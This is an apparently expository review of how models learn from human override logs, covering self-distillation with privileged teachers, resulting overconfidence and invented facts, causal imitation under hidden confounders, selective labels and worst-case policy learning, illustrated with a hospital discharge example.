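| Nurse's certainty | Probability of "keep", forward divergence | Probability of "keep", reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| 99.9% | 20.1% | 1.6% |

The true share of patients who need another night is 20%. The reverse divergence gives a much lower figure, and the error grows as the nurse becomes more certain. A developer who got 6% this way and compared it with the 9% threshold worked out earlier would send everyone home.

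Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the forward divergence pushes the student's entropy above the teacher's. They found that the reverse divergence lowers entropy until the gap between student and teacher becomes too large. Ordinary imitation minimises the log loss, which is a special case of the forward divergence, so copying the actions in an override log should not make a model too sure of what the human would do.

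Kim and colleagues' step-by-step runs used a compromise between the two directions, so the direction can't explain everything. The baseline also matters, because the theorem compares the student with the teacher, whereas Kim and colleagues compare the student with itself before training. In their main model, entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, while the teacher, which is the same model with the solution in view, had an entropy of 0.218. The student therefore ended up slightly less certain than the teacher and much more certain than before training, which is roughly consistent with both accounts. In another of their models, self-distillation barely changed entropy, from 0.100 to 0.099.

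The student's capacity probably matters too, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect. Within one family of models, Kim and colleagues found that AIME scores fell 46% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 12% for one with 8 billion. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model from the fine-tuning experiment lost 41%. Shen and colleagues found that the same training made entropy collapse in one model and rise in another, which had started out less certain.

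Measurements of uncertainty can also disagree. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) counted the same ten hedging words and found that they became more frequent during standard self-distillation. The prompt format may be one reason, because in some versions the teacher runs in a "thinking" mode that produces long, hesitant reasoning and the student does not. Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the gap between their smallest student and its teacher to this difference in format, and 30% to the content of the solution. A student could pick up a more hesitant style from such a teacher even if the solution discourages doubt.

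Entropy is also a poor measure of how widely a model searches. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share solved within 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. Yet the model had higher entropy than one trained on rewards.

There is strong evidence that a teacher with a full worked solution can train the doubt out of a student that reasons in the same style. The broader claim that better-informed teachers make students more certain is not well supported.

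### Confidence given as a number

Users are more likely to act on a stated percentage than on how often a model wrote "maybe". In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. A teacher with the correct answer in its prompt gives a figure close to 1, and self-distillation trains the student to do the same.

On science questions, one version of the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence from 0.90 to 0.97 and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The model was still very overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 59 percentage points to 48. Zhang and colleagues write that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse, yet the gap narrowed in all eight comparisons they report, sometimes only slightly.

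The evidence is stronger for one of the models in a test of tool use. Its average confidence rose to 0.996, which left almost no room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, counting ties as failures. But this measure fell in two of the four comparisons for that training method and rose in the other two.

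Their remedy still has the student learn its answers from the informed teacher, but trains its stated confidence to match its own success rate over several unaided attempts. In the tool-use test, this cut the gap from 32 points to about −1 without lowering accuracy. The method needs a way to check the student's answers, which an override log without outcomes doesn't provide.

Even when a model has been trained well to state its confidence, the figure it gives may not measure what a user expects. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether the model will commit to an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

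### Where self-distillation improved results

In results that Kim and colleagues review, self-distillation worked well on science questions, tool use and programming. It was more accurate than training on rewards, with much shorter answers and fewer hedging words. They attribute the difference between these results and those in mathematics to how varied the problems are. The chemistry questions fall into six types, and the programming set has only 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics training set has 14,000 problems, and the tests use new ones.

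They tested this by training on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind training on rewards. But on new competition problems, the smallest training sets hurt performance most. Confident, brief answers seem to suit familiar problems, where there is little left to work out.

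Mathematics results are also mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that standard self-distillation raised average competition scores by 3.05 points for their smallest model, 1.98 for the next and 0.14 for the largest. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) also lists several methods that report gains, some of which combine the teacher's feedback with a check on whether the final answer is correct.

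Override logs often come from repetitive work, but that alone does not put them on the favourable side, because variety is only one factor. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gap in skill, which a student can close, from a gap in information, which leaves the student able only to mimic the better-informed answers. Practice at balancing chemical equations teaches a student a method that works on the next equation, but practice cannot supply the information that the discharge model lacks.

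### Invented facts

This worry predates self-distillation. In a 2023 talk, Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that imitating human-written answers can teach a language model to make things up. If a labeller writes a correct answer using a fact the model doesn't know, the example can't teach the model to draw on its own knowledge, so the model learns to make confident statements of that kind whether or not it has any basis for them. Conversely, if the labeller writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold answers it could give.

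Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They questioned a model repeatedly to find out which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could answer before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

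Later work supports a qualified version of Schulman's argument. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies it had written with access to retrieved documents. These were more accurate than the ones it wrote unaided, but training on them made its unaided biographies less accurate. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model tends to answer unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer such questions in training. It invents facts if those training answers were confident facts, and says "I don't know" if that was the answer it was trained to give. The damage therefore depends on which answers the training data contain for questions unfamiliar to the model, and developers can change those answers.

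These experiments used worked solutions, task feedback or known facts, not human override logs, so a hospital can't use their percentages to predict how overconfident its discharge model would become. Most override logs also record only an action, such as "keep overnight", without any reasoning that training could strip of its doubts. The results on hedging words therefore barely apply to these logs, and misreading the override rate as an error rate is the more likely mistake.

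The argument about invented facts applies more directly to logs of edited text. In the medical notes described earlier, clinicians often added things that the software's inputs did not support. Suppose a doctor adds "lives alone, daughter visits on Sundays" to a draft because the patient said so. A model trained on many such edits may learn that good notes include details about the patient's home life, and invent them for the next patient.

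## When can information available only in training still help?

Information available only in training can still help if it shows which examples the model should discount, or if the model can learn to infer that information from its own inputs. For a model that recommends discharges, a typed override comment such as "nobody at home" could help in either way. But the model can't account for who is at home when it assesses a new patient unless something in that patient's record hints at it.

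### Knowing which examples are hard

Vapnik and Vashist introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. Robert and Qader explain that in this model, the extra information helps the learner identify difficult examples but is not used in the final decision rule.

The method modifies the support vector machine, a standard way of sorting cases into two groups. Let xᵢ be patient i's record as a list of numbers, and let yᵢ be +1 if the nurse kept the patient and −1 if not. The machine computes a score w·x + b and suggests "keep" when the score is positive. Training chooses w and b to minimise

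½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ measures how far patient i's score falls short of being clearly right. C sets the penalty for slack, and the first term keeps the rule simple. In this ordinary version every patient has a separate slack, so training can excuse anyone who doesn't fit. The modified version computes the slack from the privileged information xᵢ*:

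ξᵢ = w*·xᵢ* + b*.

Training also penalises large values of w* to keep this second formula simple. It can now make an exception for a patient only if the privileged information explains why that case is difficult. After training, the developer discards w* and b* and uses only w and b.

Suppose nurses had typed in their reasons for a batch of old overrides. A note saying "nobody at home" would explain why a patient with normal readings stayed, so training would not distort the rule about temperature and oxygen to fit that patient. The hospital could learn a better rule from the same number of cases. But that rule would still discharge people with nobody at home, which is the more serious mistake.

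In 2016, Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected this idea to distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps.

1. Train a teacher on the privileged information.
2. Store the teacher's probability sᵢ for each training case.
3. Train a student on the ordinary inputs to minimise the average of (1 − λ) · loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · loss(sᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where f(xᵢ) is the student's prediction and λ sets how closely it follows the teacher instead of the recorded answer.

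Probabilities can be better training targets than yes-or-no outcomes because they are less noisy. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and an average 20% risk of harm at home. A student model trained on their outcomes would estimate that risk with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If a teacher with more information correctly assigned half the patients a 10% risk and half a 30% risk, training on those probabilities would reduce the standard error to 1 point. The student would still estimate about 20% for every patient, because the records don't show which half a patient belongs to.

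### What the learner has to recover

Reducing noise is not enough when the right action depends on the hidden fact. Robert and Qader use a condition from robotics, under which privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives during deployment, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it.

*Learning by Cheating* successfully trained a driving system in two stages. One agent received the exact layout of the scene and learned to drive. A second agent, the student, had only a camera and learned to imitate the first. This worked because the camera image shows most of what the layout contained. In the door game described earlier, nothing the student could see indicated the right door, so the result was an imitation gap. A single driving system could face both situations. For example, if its camera shows the car ahead but not a cyclist behind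 a parked lorry, the student could learn the right response to the car but only an average of the first agent's actions for the cyclist.

RMA, a method for walking robots, trains a student network to estimate information that is available only in training. In simulation, the developers know how slippery the ground is and how heavy a load the robot carries, and the controller learns to walk using those facts. The student learns to estimate them from the robot's recent movements and commands. For instance, if a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the ground is probably slippery. On a real robot, the controller uses the student's estimates in place of the true values.

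### A test for when imitation can match the expert

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out an exact condition for a single decision, using a causal diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. X is the human's action, and Y is the result that matters, which the log need not contain.

1. Draw everything that influences X or Y, whether or not the log records it.
2. Delete the arrows that lead out of X. This removes the action's own effect and leaves only the other connections between X and Y.
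3. Look for a set Z of recorded inputs that makes X and Y statistically independent in the reduced diagram.

If such a set exists, a model that reproduces the human's frequencies, P(X | Z), will match the human's average performance. Otherwise, no method can guarantee a match in every situation that fits the diagram, though the recorded data sometimes make a match possible.

In the discharge case, an empty home directly affects both the nurse's decision and the patient's health. Nothing in the record blocks that connection, so there is no guarantee unless the hospital adds a field for who is at home. The stopped transport does not directly affect the patient's health, so the condition already holds.

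A model that matches the human also copies the human's mistakes, so the condition's usefulness depends on how good the overrider's decisions are. Somebody also has to draw the diagram from knowledge of the job, because not every missing arrow can be identified from the log alone.

### The car horn

A case with a car horn shows that the model doesn't always need the fact that the human used. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to horns and a learner whose recordings have no sound. F, B and S describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is

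H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S,

where ⊕ means that the result is 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. The driver's action X copies the horn. The reward is 1 if X equals F ⊕ B ⊕ S and 0 otherwise, so the driver always scores 1.

A learner with cameras on all sides hears nothing, but it can work out the horn signal from the traffic, so it also scores 1. In the next case, the learner has no side camera, F = 1 and B = 0.

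| Traffic to the side (unseen) | Horn | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are equally likely and look the same to the learner, so either action is right half the time. The other values of F and B give the same result. Every rule based on the two remaining views, including every imitator, therefore scores 0.5.

The example is extreme, because this formula makes two views out of three worthless, whereas in real traffic they would usually help. But the point about the horn also applies to hospitals. If a nurse learns by telephone that a patient's home is empty, the model doesn't need a recording of the call as long as a social worker's form in the record contains the same fact.

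### Clues that build up over time

Several observations may reveal what one does not. According to Shao and colleagues, the best imitator with access to the history h follows

π(h) = E[π_E(s, u) | h],

where s is the current state, u the private fact and π_E the expert's rule. This is still an average of the expert's actions, but only over the values of u that remain plausible after h. The more the history narrows them down, the closer the imitator comes to the expert.

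Suppose the discharge record also showed whether each patient had a visitor on each of the last three days. As before, one patient in five has nobody at home. Say these patients have a visitor on 20% of days and the others on 70%, independently from day to day.

| Days with a visitor | Chance that nobody is at home | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | Keep |
| 1 | 34% | Keep |
| 2 | 5% | Discharge |
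| 3 | 0.6% | Discharge |

The last column uses the 9% threshold from earlier. With the same harm assigned to each mistake, the average harm would be 0.38 per patient, compared with 0.80 for keeping everyone. But visits are only a proxy for having someone at home, so if the hospital banned visitors during a flu outbreak, every patient would soon look as if they had nobody there.

History can also be informative in the log but useless to the model when it acts. Kumor and colleagues construct a two-step case with two hidden coin tosses, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1. The expert sees U₁ and copies it as the first action, X₁ = U₁. The expert then sees a recorded signal, Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, and copies it as the second action, X₂ = Z. The reward is 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, which is always true for the expert.

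Anyone reading the expert's log can work out U₂ from Z, because the expert's first action reveals U₁. The imitator has to guess its first action, so that action reveals nothing about U₁. Without U₁, Z doesn't help the imitator find U₂, and it scores 0.5 whatever it does next. This case would have passed an older criterion for sequences of actions. The new criterion works backwards from the last action and checks each action on the assumption that the imitator has already taken over the later ones.

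Working backwards also identifies early mistakes that don't matter. Suppose a model makes a provisional discharge plan on Monday, and a form showing who is at home arrives on Tuesday. If Tuesday's decision is based on the form and nothing depends on the plan, a mistake in the plan does no harm.

A learner that receives rewards can also test its guesses. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, use expert records to estimate which hidden situations are common. Their learner picks a plausible situation at random, acts as if it were the real one, and updates its estimate from the reward. If experts use only two of ten options, the learner can concentrate on those two. In one of their examples, a teaching system can't observe a student's learning style, but the style stays the same from lesson to lesson,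 so the system can find out what works.

Trial and error fails if the hidden fact changes every time. Balazadeh and colleagues give the example of two options, one worth 1 and the other 0, whose values swap at random. Any choice is wrong half the time, however long the learner keeps trying. Hospital discharge is closer to this case, since each patient has a different home situation and the model may not get a second try after a wrong discharge.

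### What to show a language model's teacher

Self-distillation lets developers choose what extra information the teacher sees. In mathematics, as explained earlier, a capable enough student could recover all of that information. Several teams compared the options in 2026, and early results favoured giving the teacher hints rather than answers. Yu and colleagues used a teacher with 8 billion parameters to train a student with 1.7 billion, and varied the extra information the teacher received.

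| Extra information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Hints for each step, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |

The method was designed around hints that leave out the working, so the comparison probably favours such hints. For questions about images, providing the final answer worked better than providing no extra information, but labelled boxes around the relevant objects worked better still. A student can learn to find those objects, as the recoverability condition requires. *VC-OPD* (2026) also compares kinds of help for image questions, and finds that the teacher that scores best with its extra information does not necessarily produce the best student.

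Feedback on the student's own attempt can also help. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a larger model copy the correct steps of each attempt and rewrite only the wrong ones. The student scored 35.8% on competition-style problems when its teacher was given this step-aligned critique, 30.6% when the teacher was given a reference solution instead, and 19.7% when trained on rewards alone. The reference solution led the teacher to mark down even correct steps because its wording differed from the student's.

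The 5-point lead over the reference solution is weak evidence, because the test had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best checkpoint. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that logs of edited text could be useful. A doctor who corrects one sentence of a drafted note and leaves the rest alone produces something much like a step-aligned critique.

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences between kinds of help. The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions for student models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

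| Extra information | 1.7 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a suitable method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General framing of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

No kind of help was best at every size. Oddly, a category averaging 18 tokens did about as well as a solution averaging 657. Perhaps the information itself had little effect.

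### Controls with the wrong information

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. On the 2024 AIME competition, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with matching solutions and 55.8% with solutions to other problems. The mismatched solutions gave the highest score in eight of nine comparisons. The teacher's prompt still mattered, since physics examples gave much worse results than mathematical ones.

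Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, included a teacher that saw no solution. Only the teacher ran in "thinking" mode, so the student could still learn from it. Their smaller model gained 1.8 points without any solution, 1.7 with a wrong answer and 3.1 with a polished solution, the best of six kinds of help. The extra 1.3 points were not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds. But replacing the solution with one of the same length from another problem lowered the score by about 2 points in two single runs, contrary to what Ichihara and colleagues found. The right solution may add a little, but most of the gain did not depend on it.

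Solutions shown only to the teacher can help the student even when they are incorrect. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a stronger model's attempts. On text problems, correct and incorrect attempts both raised scores by 1.95 points. On problems with images, correct attempts added 3.7 points and incorrect ones 3.0. A student that directly imitated the attempts on image problems gained 2.1 points from correct ones and 0.9 from incorrect ones. The incorrect attempts were probably near misses, because they came from problems that the stronger model had also solved, and 69% of the student's own attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer. Training on the final actions in an override log is closer to direct imitation, where errors in the examples reduce the gains more.

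He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that an informed teacher mainly controls how long the student thinks. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to move away from its teacher, its AIME score rose from about 26% to 74% and its answers became nearly four times as long. Giving the teacher unrelated solutions produced almost the same result. But they had switched off the model's built-in thinking mode. In tests by Tian and colleagues, presumably with that mode on, the same model scored 75% before any training, so the training may mostly have restored an ability the model already had.

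These controls weaken the evidence that privileged information itself helps in mathematics. They don't contradict the recoverability condition, which concerns whether a student can use the information, not whether the information caused a particular gain.

### Which reasons an override model could recover

Whether information available only in training can help with an override log depends on the reason for the override. The table shows whether the condition holds for cases from earlier sections and for two new ones, a falling oxygen level and a doctor who likes short notes.

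| Reason for the override | Possible trace in the inputs | Could the model recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen has been falling for four days | The readings | Yes |
| A padded coat squashes to half its listed size | The product code | Yes, after enough overrides of that product |
| This doctor likes short notes | The doctor's earlier edits | Yes, if the model receives them |
| The patient seems muddled | An extra blood test | Partly, while staff keep ordering the test |
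| Nobody is at home | Visitor records | Partly, as a probability |
| The lift in the patient's building is broken | None | No |
| Transport has stopped for the day | None | No, but the patient's health doesn't depend on it |

A typed reason is most useful in the top row, where it can direct the model to a pattern already in the readings. The model can infer the coat and the doctor's taste because they stay the same from one case to the next, but it can't infer a lift breakdown, which happens without warning and leaves nothing in a medical record.

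A hospital could first check whether a particular override reason is likely to be useful in training. Staff would record who is at home for a few hundred patients, including those they send home, because comments on overrides alone would leave out the other patients. The hospital would then train a model to predict the answer from the usual inputs. If the model gave every patient about 20%, training on the notes would not help a discharge model distinguish between patients. If it gave some patients 5% and others 60%, and those figures were accurate for new patients, training with the notes would be worth trying. The hospital should also repeat the training with the notes shuffled among patients, as Ichihara and colleagues did with solutions. If the shuffled notes helped just as much, the improvement would not be coming from what the nurses knew.

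## Can recorded outcomes make up for the missing reasons?

Recorded outcomes can mislead a model when the log omits the nurse's reasons. Data on how each patient fared could help the model learn which action works better without knowing why the nurse chose it. But a hidden confounder, such as an empty home, can affect both the nurse's choice and how the patient fares, making the better action look like the worse one.

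### A comparison that points the wrong way

In the earlier example, one in five of the patients with identical records has nobody at home. We now assume that another night in hospital reduces the risk for these patients but doesn't remove it.

| Who is at home | Share of patients | Risk of a bad outcome after discharge | Risk after another night | Nurse's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 50% | 20% | Keep |
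| Somebody | 80% | 5% | 5% | Discharge |

The log lacks the first column. In it, 20% of the patients who stayed had bad outcomes, compared with 5% of those who went home, so another night appears to quadruple the risk. A model that learned from this comparison would discharge everyone, and the average risk would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. Keeping everyone would lower it to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

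The nurse's own decisions also give 8%, with far fewer nights in hospital. Copying the nurse's most common action would also mean discharging everyone, but a developer who had used outcomes would probably trust that rule more.

Doctors have made the opposite mistake, with a treatment that looked better than it was. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study that suggested hormone replacement therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. Doctors had increasingly prescribed it for prevention. A randomised trial then found more heart disease among women who received it, researchers stopped that part of the trial early, and prescriptions fell by 80%. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the data didn't capture.

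### Outcomes that nobody sees

Each patient has two possible outcomes, one after discharge and one after another night, but the log can contain only the outcome of the action somebody took. This is called the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

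Many methods handle missing outcomes by assuming that they are missing at random. This means that, among cases with the same record, those with a missing outcome would have fared like those with a recorded one. The naive comparison above relies on this assumption, which fails when the overrider acts on a hidden confounder.

Without assumptions, the log gives only a range for the overall risk under each rule. If the hospital discharged everyone, the 80% of patients whom the nurse already discharges would contribute 4 percentage points of risk. The other 20% might all do well or all do badly, so the total lies between 4% and 24%. For keeping everyone, the range is 4% to 84%. Each range contains the true value for its rule, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell which rule is better.

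Such ranges can occasionally settle a question. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a draft from October 2026, Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether an existing algorithm could become more accurate for two groups of people without widening the gap between the groups' selection rates. They provide a test of whether the algorithm would be among the best available under at least one way of filling in the missing outcomes. If it would not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups however the missing outcomes turn out. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

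Another approach is to fill in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. This could work where the record explains the decision, but it helps little when patients with identical records receive different decisions.

### Limiting the influence of the hidden fact

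The marginal sensitivity model is a compromise between ignoring hidden facts and assuming nothing about them. Let e(x) be the probability that the nurse keeps a patient with record x, and e(x, u) the probability given the hidden fact u as well. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [odds of e(x, u)] / [odds of e(x)] ≤ Γ,

where the developer chooses Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, the hidden fact has no influence on the decision, and larger values allow it more. With an override rate of 20%, the odds are 0.25. If Γ is 2, the odds given the hidden fact lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so the true probability lies between 11% and 33%.

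These limits also bound the risk if every patient stayed, because they determine how much weight each recorded outcome can get. Going by the record alone, each patient who stayed stands in for five similar patients, because the nurse keeps one in five. But a patient whose true chance of staying was 33% stands in for only three, and one whose chance was 11% stands in for nine. To find the highest possible risk, we give the patients who fared badly a weight of nine and reduce the others' weights so that the average stays at five. This raises the observed risk of 20% to 20% × 9/5 = 36%. To find the lowest, we give the patients who fared badly a weight of three and raise the others' weights, which gives 12%.

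| Γ | Risk if the hospital discharges everyone | Risk if it keeps everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hidden fact has no influence) | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.5–6% | 12–36% |
| 4 | 4.3–8% | 8–68% |
| 10 | 4.1–14% | 5.6–78% |
| No limit | 4–24% | 4–84% |
| True value | 14% | 8% |

With Γ set to 2, the worst case for discharging everyone looks better than the best case for keeping everyone. Both true values lie outside their estimated ranges, so a developer who assumed Γ was 2 would be wrongly certain that discharging everyone is better.

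Kallus and Zhou use such limits to choose a policy.

1. Estimate from the log how often people take each action for each kind of record.
2. Choose Γ and work out the range of possible weights for each case.
3. Choose a baseline rule, usually the current standard of care.
4. For a candidate rule, find the weights within those ranges that make it look worst compared with the baseline.
5. Adjust the rule to make this worst case as good as possible, and keep the baseline if no rule beats it.

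They proved that if Γ is large enough, the resulting policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. In the discharge case, suppose the baseline is to keep everyone. With Γ below 4, the procedure would switch to discharging everyone and raise the risk from 8% to 14%. With Γ above 4, it would stay with the baseline. But if the baseline were to discharge everyone, the procedure would stay with that at every value of Γ, even though keeping everyone would lower the risk to 8%.

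### How large should Γ be?

No finite Γ fits a nurse who always acts on the hidden fact. Such a nurse keeps every patient with nobody at home, so the probability of keeping them is 100% and the odds are infinite. Even if the nurse were slightly inconsistent, keeping 96% of the patients with nobody at home and 1% of the others, the override rate would still be 20% and Γ would have to be 96. The perfectly consistent nurse's log also contains no discharged patients who had nobody at home, so no analysis of that log could reveal their 50% risk.

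Kallus and Zhou's own version needs a smaller Γ because it conditions on how the patient would fare instead of on the hidden fact. Of every 100 patients, 14 would do badly after discharge, and the nurse keeps 10 of them and discharges 4. Their odds of discharge are therefore 0.4, compared with 4 for all patients, which is a factor of 10. The other combinations of action and outcome need smaller factors, so a Γ of 10 is enough. But this calculation uses the 50% risk, which the developer doesn't know.

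One common way to choose Γ is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, though age mattered more. Kallus and Zhou suggest guarding against hidden factors of about that strength. For override logs, this benchmark could be far too low. The system has already used the recorded inputs to make its suggestion, so whatever still prompts an override is more likely to be unrecorded.

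Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, also note that it is hard to judge what influenced past decisions by judges, doctors or managers. They set limits on the missing outcomes directly. In the discharge case, discharging everyone would match the nurse's 8% if the patients who stayed would have faced a 20% risk at home (4% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%). The developer then only needs to judge whether those patients' risk would have been above 20%, which experienced staff could probably answer more easily than a question about odds. Rambachan and colleagues use a similar tipping point for loan applications at an Australian bank, asking how strong the hidden confounding would have to be for an apparent difference in a credit score's accuracy between income groups to disappear.

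### Tests of worst-case learning

Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational hormone study and tested them on 13,594 from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented bonus for treatment, which they varied. With moderate bonuses, policies from standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while those from the worst-case method did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the bonus made treatment good for almost everyone, the worst-case method was too cautious and standard methods did better.

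*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the calculation with an exact formula that makes it more stable. In the paper's simulations, standard methods did slightly better when confounding was weak (a true Γ of 2), improving on random treatment by 1.3, compared with 1.1 for the new method. With a true Γ of 10, the new method improved on random treatment by 0.64, Kallus and Zhou's by 0.16 and standard methods by less than 0.1.

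They also took data from a randomised stroke trial, removed certain patients based on their blood pressure, and then deleted the blood pressure readings. Their method chose the best treatments overall, and did best with Γ at 24. This is a fair test of the method, but the researchers created the confounding themselves and could check each policy against the trial, which a hospital with only a log could not do.

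Repeated decisions make the limits much less useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and to the treatment of autistic children. Conclusions could hold with Γ above 5 when a hidden factor affected only one decision, but the ranges became uninformative at a Γ of around 1.5 when hidden factors affected every decision. The uncertainty multiplies with each decision, so over ten decisions a Γ of 1.5 can change a weight by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

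Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use the same kind of limits to decide which cases to leave to a human. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) adds the option of letting people choose whether to join a programme.

### When the missing fact arrives later

Suppose the hospital adds a field for who is at home after years of keeping a log without it. The old log can still be useless for imitation, even though the new model's input includes the fact that prompted the old overrides. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen if the hidden fact has become more common or rarer since the log was made.

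The old log shows that the nurse kept 20% of patients, but not which ones. If 20% of today's patients have nobody at home, a model can match that figure by keeping exactly those patients, which is correct. But on a ward where 80% have nobody at home, the only fixed rule that keeps 20% of patients is to keep those who have someone at home and discharge everyone else. The average risk would then be 41%, the highest any rule could produce, compared with 17% under the nurse's rule.

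The general theorem applies when the hidden fact affects how good an action is but not what situation follows, and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. Two different expert policies can then leave the same log, so imitation can't distinguish them, and a policy that is the best possible under one set of rewards can be the worst possible under another. But if the rewards don't depend on the hidden fact, any fixed policy that reproduces the logged behaviour is optimal.

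A learner that also receives rewards and can try actions itself can reach the optimum despite the shift, provided that every hidden situation it meets also occurred in the log. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight the recorded episodes to resemble the learner's current situations as closely as possible, then reward the learner partly for results and partly for behaving like the reweighted expert. Their theorem doesn't show that the expert's data speed up learning, but the data did improve results in four simulated tasks in which a robot feeds, dresses or bathes a patient or gives them a drink.

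The researchers also tested imitation without rewards in a simulated recommender system. When the mix of users matched the log, the imitator reached the best possible score. Its score fell as the mix moved further from the log's, and at the largest shift it had learned a disastrous policy while still appearing to imitate the expert well.

Learning from rewards requires trying actions, which for a discharge system means sending real patients home. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) aims to make this practice more efficient by turning a confounded log into extra rewards that guide the learner, but the learner still needs somewhere to practise.

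### Letting chance decide some cases

Randomisation makes the action independent of the hidden fact. In randomised blocking, the system ignores a random share of the overrides and carries out its own suggestion, as Zalando did with price cuts. The difference in outcomes between blocked and unblocked overrides then estimates the overrides' effect, even if nobody knows the reasons for them.

In a hospital, such an experiment could seriously harm patients. Suppose the nurse wants to keep 500 of these patients and the hospital discharges a random 50 of them anyway. About 25 would fare badly, compared with 10 if they had stayed, so showing that the nurse was right would mean harming about 15 people. Even showing people different advice can be unacceptable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, rules out deliberately showing staff less favourable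 scores for some applicants.

The hospital could randomise in the safer direction by keeping some of the patients the nurse would discharge. Their risk would be 5%, the same as for those who went home. Combining this with the 20% risk for patients the nurse keeps anyway gives the correct 8% for keeping everyone, and removes the false impression that a night in hospital is dangerous. The experiment would use extra beds rather than endanger patients, but it would not show what would happen if the patients the nurse keeps went home.

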